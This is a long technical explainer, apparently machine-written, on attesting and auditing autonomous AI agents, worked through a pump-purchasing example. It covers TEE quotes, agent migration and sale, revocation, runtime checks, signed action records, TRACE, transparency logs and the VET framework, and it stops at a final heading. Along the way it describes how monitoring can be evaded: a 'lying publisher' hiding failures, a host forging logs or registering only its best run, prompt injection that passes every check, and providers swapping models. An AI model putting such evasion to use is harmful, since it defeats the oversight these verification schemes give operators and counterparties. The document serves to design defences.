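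Outsiders can at least see what the signers did. Lit Protocol's *Onchain KMS* explains how to use the blockchain to check whether the running configuration is on the list and who owns the list.

### Moving to another machine

When the manufacturer moves the agent to a new server, the old copy may keep running. Each copy could then order 400 pumps with a valid signature, and the supplier would ship 800. dstack doesn't prevent this, because approving a new machine doesn't remove the old one from the list of approved machines.

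*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) proposes a procedure for moving an agent to a new machine. First, the old copy stops taking work. Every action must carry an authority number, and the operator raises that number so that the old copy's is out of date. The operator then saves the agent's identity, memory and unfinished tasks, checks them and installs them on the new machine. The new copy starts work only after a further check.

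In a test of the software Enoch by its own developers, one agent kept its identity, memory and task history through changes of server and chat service and a switch from Codex to Claude. In a separate supervised test, the agent successfully moved from Codex to another system, Muse, and back all five times. The results don't show that an agent behaves the same way with a new model.

The authority number works only if the two copies and the services they use all respect it. A thief's copy with working keys can ignore it, so someone has to cancel those keys.

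### Selling the agent

An agent with a long record of paid invoices is valuable to a buyer with a bad record or none. An ERC-8004 agent is a transferable token, so its owner can sell it together with its ratings. The buyer can then change the agent's registration file and code. Xiong and colleagues note that a transfer clears the agent's wallet address, but the ratings stay because the registry stores them under the agent's number.

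Suppose the purchasing agent has paid for 60 orders when the manufacturer sells it. The new owner pays for two small orders and then asks for 400 pumps on credit. The agent has now paid for 62 orders, but only the last two are evidence of whether the new owner pays. The supplier should judge credit only by the orders since the last change of owner, and the program's reliability by those since the last important change to the code.

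The supplier may not notice when an agent is sold. ERC-8217, an Ethereum proposal, ties an agent's registration to another token, such as one that represents a project or a character. Whoever buys that token gains control of the agent, but the ownership record in ERC-8004 stays the same. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes registrations that nobody can transfer. This prevents an open sale of the registration, but the owner could still sell the private key or the whole company.

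A buyer may also want the agent's model and memory, which the seller has kept secret. *ERC-7857* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to hand them over. A program in a TEE decrypts the files, re-encrypts them with a new key and encrypts that key for the buyer. A smart contract checks proof of these steps as part of the transfer. The buyer can be confident of getting the right files, but the proof can't show that the seller kept no copy.

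On dstack, selling an agent means transferring its smart contract, which lets the buyer approve new code that receives the existing keys. Phala warns that an owner who transfers the contract to an address that can't sign permanently loses the ability to update the application.

### Cancelling what no longer holds

Suppose a bug in release 3.2.0 has leaked the agent's signing key. No single action cancels everything that depends on the release, and a different party may have to act at each layer.

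| What has to end | Who acts | What the supplier has to check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's credential | The insurer | The insurer's list of withdrawn credentials | The supplier looks only at the expiry date |
| The DID, or one of its keys | The manufacturer | The current DID document | The supplier uses an old copy |
| Approval of release 3.2.0 | The publisher and the owner of the key service's list | An up-to-date list of reference values | Running machines keep the keys they have |
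| Trust in outdated firmware | The chip maker and the cloud company | The patch level in a new quote | The verifier uses old patch data |

W3C has a standard status list for credentials, a long string of bits in which each credential has its own position. To revoke a credential, the insurer changes its bit from 0 to 1. Suppliers download the whole list, so the insurer can't tell which customer they are checking.

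If only one key has leaked, the manufacturer can replace it in the DID document. To deactivate a whole did:web identifier, the manufacturer has to delete that document, and a supplier could mistake the missing file for a broken website. The did:key method doesn't support deactivation.

Withdrawing a release can take days. On Lit's service, old releases stay approved until two signers remove them. This makes it easy to go back to an earlier version if an update fails, but it also means that versions with known bugs can stay approved. Under Phala's recommended delay, a dangerous release can keep receiving keys for 24 to 72 hours after the signers vote to remove it. Phala makes no exception for emergencies because it wants every change to be visible before it takes effect.

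Removing the release doesn't make the leaked key secret again, and the repaired version would receive the same key because its ID hasn't changed. The manufacturer needs a new key and has to remove the old one from the DID document. Zhou and colleagues also provide for replacing the key service's root key if it may have leaked. The old and new root keys both work for a while so that applications can re-encrypt their data, but a thief who has the old one could also use it during that time.

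Spina and colleagues would fail any machine whose firmware is below a minimum version, with no intermediate warning. This is stricter than Intel's sample policy, which allows a grace period.

### How long can an attacker go unnoticed?

A new quote can miss an attacker who has taken over a running program, so the MITRE draft adds checks while the agent is running, every 60 seconds by default. These checks look for changes to the operating system's core, unexpected programs and connections to unapproved addresses.

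A component called the appraiser, inside or next to the TEE, compares the findings with the expected ones and returns a pass, an alert or a fail. Another component, the publisher, sends the results to the relying party. A compromised publisher could hide a failure or resend an old pass, which the draft calls the "lying publisher" problem.

Each message must have a higher number than the last, so the relying party can detect an old passing result that is sent again. The numbering starts over after a restart, so the relying party must then require a complete new attestation. If no message arrives for two intervals, the relying party stops trusting the agent. The publisher also forwards evidence signed with TEE keys it doesn't hold, so it can't forge that evidence, and others can compare its messages with the results in a public log.

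The publisher signs its own status messages, so a supplier that checks only that signature could accept a false pass. The log helps only if someone other than the publisher writes to it.

Suppose the agent passes a check at 12:00:00 and an attacker takes it over one second later. The agent also has a short-lived credential, which the draft says should last no more than two or three intervals. In this example, the credential lasts three intervals, or 180 seconds.

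| Situation | When the supplier stops accepting orders | Attacker's window |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher reports the next check honestly | 12:01:00 | 59 seconds |
| The publisher goes silent | 12:02:00 | 119 seconds |
| The publisher goes silent, and the supplier checks only the credential, which the agent renewed at 12:01:59 | 12:04:59 | 298 seconds |

If T is the interval between checks and L is the credential's lifetime, the window in the last case is at most

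W = 2T + L.

If checks run every 60 seconds (T) and the credential lasts 180 seconds (L), the limit is 300 seconds, enough for 150 orders at one every two seconds. If the credential lasts a day, the limit rises to 24 hours and two minutes, so checking every minute helps very little unless the supplier also looks at the latest result.

All these figures assume that the next check would detect the attack. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that their checks miss attacks that change only data, such as changing a stored setting to make someone an administrator. The checks don't cover prompt injection either. An attacker who uses it to make the agent buy from the wrong firm doesn't need to change any code, so the attack could continue indefinitely while the agent passes every check.

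## How can a record of the agent's actions be tied to the attested machine?

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 40 pumps at €90 each, and the manufacturer later refuses to pay, saying the clerk had approved only four. The signed order shows that the agent asked for 40. The agent's log records what the clerk approved, but the manufacturer keeps that log on its own machine and now has a reason to alter it.

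An action record is a signed log entry that shows what an agent did, under whose authority and with what result. The software under suspicion writes this record itself. Sokolov points out that it could still produce a complete and correctly signed record even if someone had swapped the model or switched off a safety filter.

In many logs, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks every later link and reveals the edit. IETF's *VOLT Protocol* (2026), a draft for logs of this kind, warns that an attacker who controls the recording program can still write a consistent false history from the start.

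A common format doesn't solve this either. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes one for the IETF that puts an agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning in a single signed file. The recording program should sign the file only when the conversation ends or at set checkpoints, so nobody can detect changes made before then. The format does name the recording program separately from the agent, so a checker can see whether the agent kept its own log. This version of the draft expired in August 2026.

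### Putting the record into the quote

Output binding ties a record to a machine by placing the record's hash in a quote. For the pump order, it could work like this:

1. The supplier sends a nonce with its offer.
2. The agent places the order and writes a record of the clerk's approval, the order and the supplier's reply.
3. The program hashes the record together with the nonce and puts the result in the report data.
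4. The hardware signs a quote that contains this value and the program's measurement.
5. The agent gives the supplier the quote and the record.

In the toy arithmetic used earlier, suppose the record's hash is 23 and the nonce is 61. Then 7 × 23 + 61 = 222, which leaves 22 as the report data. If the manufacturer later edits the record to show an approval for four pumps, the hash changes, say to 36. The supplier now calculates 7 × 36 + 61 = 313 and expects 13, but the quote contains 22.

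The attestation quote has to cover the record. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), a draft for the IETF, notes that if the record merely refers to the quote, whoever holds the record's signing key could change the outcome, leave the reference in place and sign again.

Attesting a key once and having the program sign every record with it, as it does with orders, takes less work than getting a quote for each record. But a quote for each record also shows the machine's measurements and patch level around the time of the action, which matters if the agent runs for months between restarts.

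Neither method guarantees that the record is true. The clerk's approval reaches the program through a host machine that the manufacturer controls, so the manufacturer could send a false approval and the program would record it. To prevent this, the clerk would have to sign the approval with a key that the host can't use.

### Sokolov's experiment

Sokolov ran the test with an imitation TPM described earlier as part of an experiment on output binding, using one workstation. A simulated startup filled four measurement registers, one with a digest standing in for the agent's model. He then invented an action record, combined the hash of its outcome with a nonce and had the imitation chip sign a quote covering both. A small program checked the signature, the nonce and the registers.

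| What the checker received | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The original setup with a new nonce | Attested | The signature, nonce and registers were all correct |
| A quote made after he changed the model's digest | Contested | The signature was valid, but the registers differed from the reference |
| The first quote, replayed against a new nonce | Expired | The nonce was wrong |
| The first quote with a forged outcome | Rejected | The quote didn't match the outcome |

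The last case is the test of output binding itself. An attacker with a genuine quote couldn't attach it to a different result.

Sokolov combines the platform's status ("Attested", "Contested" or "Expired") with a separate judgement of the action ("Authorised", "Unauthorised" or "Indeterminate"), giving nine possible verdicts. The checker judges the action from the record and the applicable policy. If the pump order were authorised but contested, the log would show the clerk's approval, but a program other than the expected one would have written the log, so the approval would be poor evidence. If the order were unauthorised but attested, the genuine program would have placed an order that nobody approved, and the manufacturer should look for a fault in the program or its instructions.

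The experiment covered only three of the nine, because the made-up record was always authorised. Sokolov lists other substantial limits. The chip was an imitation, and the checking program didn't verify a manufacturer's certificates. The model's digest didn't come from an actual model file, and "Expired" was tested only with a wrong nonce, not with a lapsed certificate.

An auditor also can't confirm a record by running the model again, since the same input may produce a different order. To repeat a run exactly, the auditor would need the settings and the random number generator's starting state, and even then small rounding differences between processors could change the result. Output binding links a specific outcome to a specific machine state, which is enough for the pump dispute but doesn't show that the model would normally make that choice.

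In his later IETF draft, Sokolov replaced his own checker with Veraison, an open-source verifier. He still used the imitation chip, but this time he added the outcome's digest to a measurement register. Veraison accepted the original state but rejected a quote made with a different outcome and another with one flipped byte.

Sokolov also found that Veraison's standard procedure for TPM quotes never compared the nonce in the quote with the one it had sent. An old quote with a valid signature and matching registers could therefore pass as current, though he didn't submit one to confirm this. A simple fix is for the verifier to extract the nonce from the quote and reject the quote if the nonce differs from the expected one. He stresses that this was a community-maintained reference procedure, not a commercial service, but a supplier that relies on an outside verifier should still ask whether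 it checks nonces.

According to the draft, even a quote from a real chip would prove only that someone supplied a certain digest. The draft's main example therefore includes evidence from the other party to the transaction. A person allows an agent to pay one supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. The agent's record contains hashes of that permission, the payment instruction and the payment service's reply. The verifier confirms that the supplier and amount are within the permission, that nobody has used the same action number before, and that the hashes match the documents it has seen itself. The pump supplier could likewise check the record against its own copy of the order.

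### What a TRACE record contains

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a more ambitious attempt at a standard record. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing software, contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. Each record is a single signed token in the EAT format described earlier. *TRACE* (2026) gives a sample record with twelve fields, and for each field the supplier needs to know which party it is trusting.

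| Field | What it contains | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_profile` | The version of the format | The software that writes the record |
| `iat` | The time of issue | The clock that software uses |
| `subject` | The agent's name, in the sample a SPIFFE workload identity | The organisation that assigned the name |
| `model` | The provider, model name, version and a hash of the weights | The measured software |
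| `runtime` | The type of TEE, the measurement and an address for reference data | The hardware, for the measurement |
| `policy` | A hash of the agent's rules, their version and whether the software enforces them | The measured software |
| `data_class` | A label such as "confidential" | Whoever labelled the data |
| `tool_transcript` | A hash of the tool-call log and the number of calls | The measured software |
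| `build_provenance` | The build system, a hash and a grade for the build's security | The build system |
| `appraisal` | A verdict, the verifier's address and the policy it applied | The verifier |
| `transparency` | A link to an entry in a public log | The log's operator |
| `cnf` | A public key | The hardware and the measured software, if the quote covers the key |

Only the measurement comes directly from the hardware. The key can be nearly as reliable if the program created it inside the TEE and put the key's hash in the report data. The hardware doesn't check whether the other fields are true.

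Some of them can still be good evidence if someone has reviewed the measured software. TRACE's reference implementation sits between an agent and its tools and applies the rules to every call it receives. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools. If a reviewer confirms that this software hashes the rules it actually loads and logs every call that passes through it, the supplier can rely on `policy` and `tool_transcript`. A call that bypasses this software would be missing from both the log and the count.

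The `model` field is weaker evidence when the agent uses a model hosted by another company. The sample names an Anthropic model and includes a hash of its weights, but a customer who only sends requests to that model has no weights to hash, so the software would have to copy the hash from someone else.

The supplier can check the signature, and it can check a hash if it has the file it was computed from. But it can't tell from the record whether the data deserved the label "confidential", so *TRACE* goes too far in describing each field as independently verifiable without contacting the issuer.

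The sample also lacks several things that would help in the pump dispute. It has no nonce, so the supplier has to judge its age from the time of issue or the public log. It has a line with the verdict but neither the quote nor a signature from the verifier, and the supplier should ask for one of the two. It doesn't identify the person who approved the action, which is the central fact in Sokolov's records. Its dates are also inconsistent, since the time of issue converts to 23 June 2025 but the link to the log is dated 23 June 2026.

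### What a transparency log adds

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without leaving evidence. TRACE has one for its records. Birkholz and colleagues note in their draft on conversation records that the signer of a record can later dispute its date or say that the key had been stolen. A receipt from an independent log shows that the record existed by a certain time.

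These logs usually use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. Suppose the log holds four records with hashes 23, 58, 14 and 90, and a toy rule combines hashes a and b into (7a + b) mod 100.

| Pair | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 and 58 | 7 × 23 + 58 = 219 | 19 |
| 14 and 90 | 7 × 14 + 90 = 188 | 88 |
| 19 and 88 | 7 × 19 + 88 = 221 | 21 |

The operator signs and publishes the final value, 21. To prove that the pump record, whose hash is 23, is in the log, the operator sends the supplier only the hashes 58 and 88. The supplier combines 23 with 58 to get 19, and 19 with 88 to get 21. If the manufacturer had changed the record's hash to 36, the same steps would give 58 instead of 21. The proof stays short as the log grows because it needs only about log₂ n hashes for n records, or about 20 for a million.

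A dishonest operator could show the supplier one version of the log and the manufacturer another. The supplier and manufacturer can detect this by comparing the published values themselves or by relying on outside witnesses to compare them.

More basically, the log can't show a record that nobody submitted. A host could run the agent ten times, keep the best answer and register only that run. To prevent this, the measured program could withhold each answer until it has a receipt from the log. Ten runs would then leave ten entries, though the supplier would still have to look for them.

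Publishing hashes also carries a privacy risk. Sokolov warns that outsiders can test guesses about a supplier or an amount against the published hashes, so each record needs a random salt, just as the hidden fields of an agent card do.

### Who is behind TRACE

AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in the United Arab Emirates, developed TRACE (Linux Foundation, 2026). AMD and Intel sell the processors that produce the evidence, and Microsoft rents out confidential virtual machines. Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0 Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity* reports that OPAQUE's own product for governing agents, OPAQUE 3.0, includes the institute's quantum-resistant encryption. Channel Insider's *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* suggests that resellers could build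 governance and compliance services on the specification.

These companies have the expertise to write such a standard, but they also gain if regulators and customers come to expect hardware evidence, so their claims should be read closely. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that widespread use of TRACE would let people limit what agents may do and "prove what they actually did", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026). A TRACE record proves only what the measured software recorded.

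Moving the specification to the Linux Foundation should make it harder for OPAQUE to shape it alone, but it is less clear who will do the technical work. The foundation's 25 August announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as host. Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

The TRACE project released version 0.1 in June 2026 as a developer preview and warned that the format could change before version 1.0. TRACE supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and the NVIDIA H100, as well as a platform called "opaque" that users have to arrange with the maintainers. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads of the software package in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the count is weak evidence of how many organisations produce TRACE records,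 let alone how many check them.

### When several agents share a task

Suppose the clerk asks the purchasing agent for 40 pumps, and the purchasing agent passes the task to a sourcing agent at another firm. The sourcing agent consults a price service and orders 400. The order is wrong even though each program runs in a TEE, has a valid attestation quote, and has checked the quote of the next program.

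An attestation quote covers a program but not the instructions it receives. In their survey at Imperial College London, Forough and colleagues explain that ordinary online services can pass along a token that limits what the next service may do, while agents often pass along the user's wishes as text, which every agent on the way can change or misread. According to the survey, no standard mechanism proves that the final action stayed within what the user originally allowed.

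The agents may also apply different rules. The sourcing agent might accept a price service whose machine is missing patches, although the purchasing agent would have refused it. If the purchasing agent receives only the result of the check, it can't determine which rules were applied. The price service may also have changed since the sourcing agent checked it.

To trust the price service through the sourcing agent, the purchasing agent would need to know what the sourcing agent checked and whether the sourcing agent was allowed to vouch for others. Forough and colleagues found no complete method for combining such claims across a chain while accounting for how old each claim is, whether it has been withdrawn and what limits apply to each delegation. They consider this one of the field's more basic open problems.

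Linked action records would help with part of this problem. If the sourcing agent's record contained the hash of the clerk's signed request, the supplier could ask for the request and see that it was for 40 pumps. But if the clerk had asked for "enough pumps for the new plant", the supplier would have no definite number to compare.

The survey rates seven systems against nine security goals. Three of the systems protect a model while it answers questions, and the other four deal with agents that use tools or work together. Omega runs agents inside TEEs and checks each tool call against a policy. AttestMCP extends MCP with proof of what a tool server can do and where its messages come from. CAEC lets agents in separate TEEs on Arm processors share protected memory. BlockA2A records agents' actions on a blockchain. The table gives the ratings for the five goals that matter most in a chain.

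| Goal | Omega | AttestMCP | CAEC | BlockA2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expected code is running | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nobody has altered the tool calls | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Messages come from the stated sender | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| A checker can trace where results came from | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| The evidence is recent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

None of the seven systems fully covers both the running code and the origin of results, both of which the pump supplier would need. Omega comes closest. It fully meets five of the nine goals and partly meets the rest, but it can't fully trace results through long chains. No system fully ensures that evidence is recent. The surveyors based these ratings on their reading of each paper and didn't test the systems against each other.

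The protocols between agents add to the difficulty. Forough and colleagues cite an analysis of MCP which found that any tool server can claim any permission, and that replies from all connected servers reach the model without reliable labels showing their source. In 847 test attacks, MCP raised the success rate of prompt injection by 23% to 41% compared with similar connections that didn't use it. AttestMCP is meant to fix this, but neither MCP nor A2A has built-in attestation.

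Companies subject to the EU's AI Act or its rules for financial firms may have to show which model, tools and hardware handled regulated data. Forough and colleagues found no standard package of evidence for this in the research or the regulators' guidance. TRACE could become one for a single agent. The Linux Foundation says the specification can expand to cover multi-agent systems, but the sample record has no field linking it to another agent's record.

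## Can a proof show which model produced an answer?

The supplier can check the purchasing agent's program, key and log and still not know which language model produced the order for 400 pumps. The `model` field in a TRACE record may contain a hash that the software copied from elsewhere, and AgentDID's watermark test shows only which model produced the test answers. Better evidence depends on where the model runs. If the manufacturer runs the model inside its own TEE, the measurement can cover the model's weights. If the agent rents a model from another company over the internet, the agent's quote doesn't cover the machine that produces the answers.

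### When the model runs inside the TEE

A measured program hashes the weights like any other file. In the toy example, the register holds 62 after the settings file. If the weights have a hash of 44, the next step gives 7 × 62 + 44 = 478, which leaves 78 in the register. A cheaper model with a hash of 9 would leave 43, and the supplier would notice the difference.

If the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the measured program also has to check the GPU's separate evidence before sending the weights to it. Grigor and colleagues estimate that running a model in a TEE takes 1 to 1.3 times as long as running it unprotected.

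A company that keeps its weights secret has its own reason to want this evidence, because a customer who runs the model could copy it. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a proposed solution, the Weight Custody Manifest, whose specification has not yet reached version 1.0. It works as follows:

1. The model's builder and a custodian, who looks after the decryption key, sign a manifest. It identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the software that may run them.
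2. The customer's software asks the custodian's key service for the key and receives a nonce.
3. The software creates a temporary key pair and returns evidence from the main processor, tied to the nonce and the temporary public key. If the manifest requires it, the software adds evidence from the GPU.
4. The service checks the evidence against the manifest and confirms that nobody has withdrawn the approval.
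5. The service encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, so a machine that merely relayed someone else's evidence can't read it.

In the foundation's demonstration, the service released a placeholder key to software with an approved measurement and refused it to software with a different measurement. The demonstration used synthetic evidence and loaded no model weights, so it tested the decision rule but not the hardware. The reference software also passed 91 tests of its own, but the portable tests don't cover the GPU's signatures.

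The customer's software must renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the software must stop serving the model and wipe the key. The foundation warns that an approved program can still export the weights if its code includes a function for doing so, so someone has to review the code first.

This procedure protects the builder but not the people who receive the model's answers. The pump supplier could use the manifest to connect a measurement to particular weights, but it would still need a new quote from the manufacturer's machine and a signature linking that machine to the order.

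### Claims about a model that hardware can't check

A standard format would let the manufacturer present such evidence to any supplier. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes one to the IETF. The draft adds claims about AI models to the EAT format, but the supplier can't check all of them in the same way.

| Claim | What it states | What the supplier can rely on |
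|---|---|---|
| `ai-model-hash` | A hash of the weights and architecture | The measured software, if it computes the hash itself |
| `input-policy-digest` | A hash of the rules for the model's inputs | The measured software, if it loads and applies those rules |
| `data-retention-policy` | How long the agent keeps data, such as "24h" | A review of the code, and the operator's word about any copies elsewhere |
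| `training-data-id` | The dataset used for training | The word of whoever trained the model |
| `training-geo-region` | The countries the training data came from | The word of whoever trained the model |
| `dp-epsilon` | How strongly the training protected individuals' data, with lower numbers meaning more protection | The word of whoever trained the model |

Messous describes the claims as "measurable, cryptographically verifiable", which is true of the hashes but not of the training claims. Training took place before the agent started, usually on other machines. A TEE could have recorded evidence during training, but a quote from the machine running the model today can't recreate that evidence. Models trained on different data have different hashes, but a hash doesn't show which data the developer used.

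An agent with several models can list each one with its own hash. If any model fails its check, the verifier must reject the whole agent unless its policy allows an exception. For a model rented over the internet, the draft recommends giving an identifier that the verifier can match with a statement signed by the model's provider. The supplier then has to trust the provider. This version of the draft expired in August 2026 with its security section still empty.

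### When another company runs the model

If the purchasing agent sends its prompts to `api.modelcompany.example`, its attestation quote can show that an unmodified program sent the request to that address and handled the reply correctly. The quote can't show which model produced the reply, because it doesn't cover what happened after the request arrived at the server.

According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a model company could save money by sending the request to a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely, cutting off earlier parts of the conversation or returning an old answer to a similar question. A signed receipt naming the model wouldn't rule this out, because it would come from the same company. The company could run its model in a TEE and publish attestation quotes, but Grigor and colleagues consider this impractical for most large services. Song adds that this option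 doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium AI chips.

The supplier therefore has to worry about both the manufacturer hosting the agent and the company providing the model. VET, the framework Grigor and colleagues published in December 2025, deals with the manufacturer and assumes the model provider is honest.

### How VET defines a genuine answer

VET starts with an agent identity document. Like an agent card, it describes the agent, but it also specifies how to check the model and each tool. The purchasing agent's might look like this, with the hashes and keys shortened:

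```
{
  "agent_name": "Purchasing Agent",
  "core": {
    "model": "example-model-2026-09",
    "endpoint": "https://api.modelcompany.example/v1/messages",
    "injection_algorithm_uid": "sha256:8afc...",
    "parsing_algorithm_uid": "sha256:e34f...",
    "verification": {
      "TLSNotary": { "notary_public_key": "ecdsa-p256:04a1..." }
    }
  },
  "tools": [{
    "name": "PumpPrices",
    "endpoint": "https://prices.example/pumps",
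    "verification": {
      "ProxyTEE": { "tee_type": "IntelTDX",
                    "enclave_public_key": "ecdsa-p256:048f..." }
    }
  }]
}
```

The two "algorithm" entries identify the code that turns the transcript into a web request and extracts the model's answer from the reply. A checker can run this code itself to confirm that the host didn't add anything to the prompt.

An execution trace is the list of steps in one run, including the model's text, its tool calls and their results. VET counts a message m as an authentic output of agent A if a valid trace τ of that agent contains m, either as text from the model or as an input to a tool:

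m ∈ L_A if and only if there is a τ such that ValidTrace_A(τ) = 1 and m appears in τ.

L_A is the set of all the agent's authentic outputs. Taken literally, the formula would count almost any text as authentic, because a language model can produce it with some tiny probability. A host could then write a plausible trace for whatever order it liked. To prevent this, Grigor and colleagues require in a footnote that the message come from an actual run.

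A proof system for these messages needs to be complete and sound. Completeness means the checker always accepts the proof of an honest run. Soundness means a host with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting an inauthentic message accepted.

### Why the weakest component matters most

Nobody has to prove the whole agent in one go. According to VET's composition theorem, if the proof system for each component is complete and sound, then so is the combination. The combination resists only the attackers that every component resists:

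Adv_A = Adv_Core ∩ Adv_1 ∩ … ∩ Adv_n.

Here Adv_Core is the set of attackers that the model's proof system can withstand, Adv_1 to Adv_n are the sets for the n tools, and ∩ means "in both sets". The result holds because the checker verifies every component's proof and confirms that each tool result reappears in the model's next input. A false message can therefore pass only if at least one component's proof is forged.

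By the same argument, one forgery can be enough. Suppose the purchasing agent also gets freight costs from a committee of seven computers that decides by majority.

| What the attacker controls | Model's answer | Pump price | Freight cost | Whole order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the host | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| The host and the notary's key | Can be forged | Protected | Protected | Can be forged |
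| The host and the TEE key behind the price feed | Protected | Can be forged | Protected | Can be forged |
| The host and four committee members | Protected | Protected | Can be forged | Can be forged |

In the third case, the attacker changes the price of a pump from €90 to €60. The model receives the false price and decides to buy 400. Its answer is genuine and has a valid proof, but the order is based on the false price.

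A long run of strong proofs, by contrast, adds little risk. If an attacker has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of forging each of 200 proofs, the chance of forging at least one is at most one in five million. If one more component has a 1% chance of forgery, the attacker will target that one.

### A TEE proxy or a notary

The purchasing agent connects to the model company over TLS, but the host can't prove what the company sent by saving the conversation. TLS gives both ends the same encryption keys, so the host could have written the company's half itself. VET offers two ways around this, and neither requires the model company to change anything.

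A TEE proxy is a small measured program that passes messages between the agent and an outside service and signs a record of what each side sent. It has to see everything unencrypted, including the agent's system prompt and the key to its account. Grigor and colleagues argue that keeping data secret in a TEE is harder than keeping a program unaltered, because side-channel attacks can leak secrets without altering the program. They recommend the proxy mainly for public data, such as market prices.

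With a notarised transcript, which the paper calls a Web Proof, a second party called a notary helps to run the connection:

1. The host and the notary open the TLS connection together, each with part of the secret keys, so neither can complete it alone.
2. The host can read the conversation, but the notary learns neither its contents nor which website is involved.
3. At the end, the notary signs a cryptographic fingerprint of the transcript.
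4. The host shows the supplier the parts that matter, such as the model's answer, and hides the account key. The supplier checks those parts against the notary's signature and the website's certificate.

A host working with a dishonest notary could invent the whole conversation. The supplier should therefore refuse a notary that belongs to the manufacturer. Grigor and colleagues suggest using an independent organisation, dividing the role among several parties or running the notary in a TEE.

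Both methods show that a server at the model company's address gave a particular answer to a particular request. Any model name in the answer is the company's own label. The supplier therefore learns which company answered, but has to trust the company about which model it used.

### What the extra proof costs in time

Grigor and colleagues timed both methods with 500-byte requests and replies of about one kilobyte. The table shows the average time per message in seconds.

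| Model | Direct | TEE proxy | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The proxy adds very little delay. Notarised messages get slower as the conversation grows, because the agent sends the whole history to the model each time and the notary's work increases with the length of the transcript. The size of the model makes almost no difference. According to the paper, the overhead is typically below three times the direct call, but by the 32nd message it was higher than that for four of the five models and nearly eight times the direct call for the smallest. The agent can limit the growth by summarising older messages.

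In the team's first design, one long connection carried the whole conversation. A six-message session took 9.8 seconds to set up and was about the most the notary could handle. The improved version prepares a new short connection while the previous request is still running, which cut the setup time to about 1.5 seconds and allowed 32 messages. Putting the notary in a TEE raised the total time for 32 messages from 136 to 152 seconds. The team's own notaries accepted 64 kilobytes in each direction per connection, or roughly 10,000 words, which would be too little for an agent that reads long contracts. A public notary accepted only 4 kilobytes of requests.

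The paper estimates an overhead of about 1× for a TEE proxy, 2–5× for notarised transcripts and 100–10,000× for cryptographic proofs of the model's computation.

### A trading agent with proofs

To try out the framework, Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, an agent that manages a cryptocurrency portfolio. It gets prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket, a betting site, and asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade. It then trades on a decentralised exchange. With each decision, it publishes a trace that anyone can check on a web page.

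The market data is public, so it goes through a TEE proxy. For requests to the model, the team compared the proxy with a notarised transcript in 20 runs each. A decision took 4.20 seconds on average with the proxy and 5.80 seconds with the transcript. They chose the transcript because the requests include an account key and may include a secret prompt, and the extra 1.6 seconds hardly matters for an agent that trades only periodically.

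VeriTrade's followers would have better evidence than Truth Terminal's followers had. They could confirm that the model's answer came from Anthropic's server and that the host hadn't rewritten it. But the composition theorem implies that an attacker who broke the proxy's TEE could still feed the model false prices.

The host could also reuse an old proof, because VET doesn't check when a run took place. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or random numbers from a public source. For the pump order, the supplier could ask the agent to include its nonce in the notarised request.

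### Why the supplier can't run the model again

A language model normally chooses each token, a word or part of a word, at random from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Even if the model's weights are public, the supplier may therefore get a different answer when trying to check the original by giving the same model the same prompt.

Suppose that at one point the candidates are "40" with a probability of 70%, "400" with 20% and "4" with 10%. Two honest runs choose the same one with a probability of

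0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54.

If a reply contains 20 such choices, the chance that both runs match on all of them is 0.54²⁰, or about 1 in 225,000, so a different answer is not evidence of cheating.

Even with the same seed (the random number generator's starting value), rounding differences can change the answer. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that the results depend on the GPU software, the number of requests processed together and the order in which the computer adds numbers. If a computer rounds to whole numbers after every step, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, an error can change which one the model picks, and that can change every later token. Engineers can make a model's calculations repeatable, but this usually slows the model.

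*TOPLOC* proposes a more tolerant check. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of the numbers the model computed internally during the run, and the checker compares it with its own run, allowing for small differences. In the paper's tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Song points out that such checks require the weights, the full prompt and the seed, which customers of a closed model never have.

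### Proving the calculation itself

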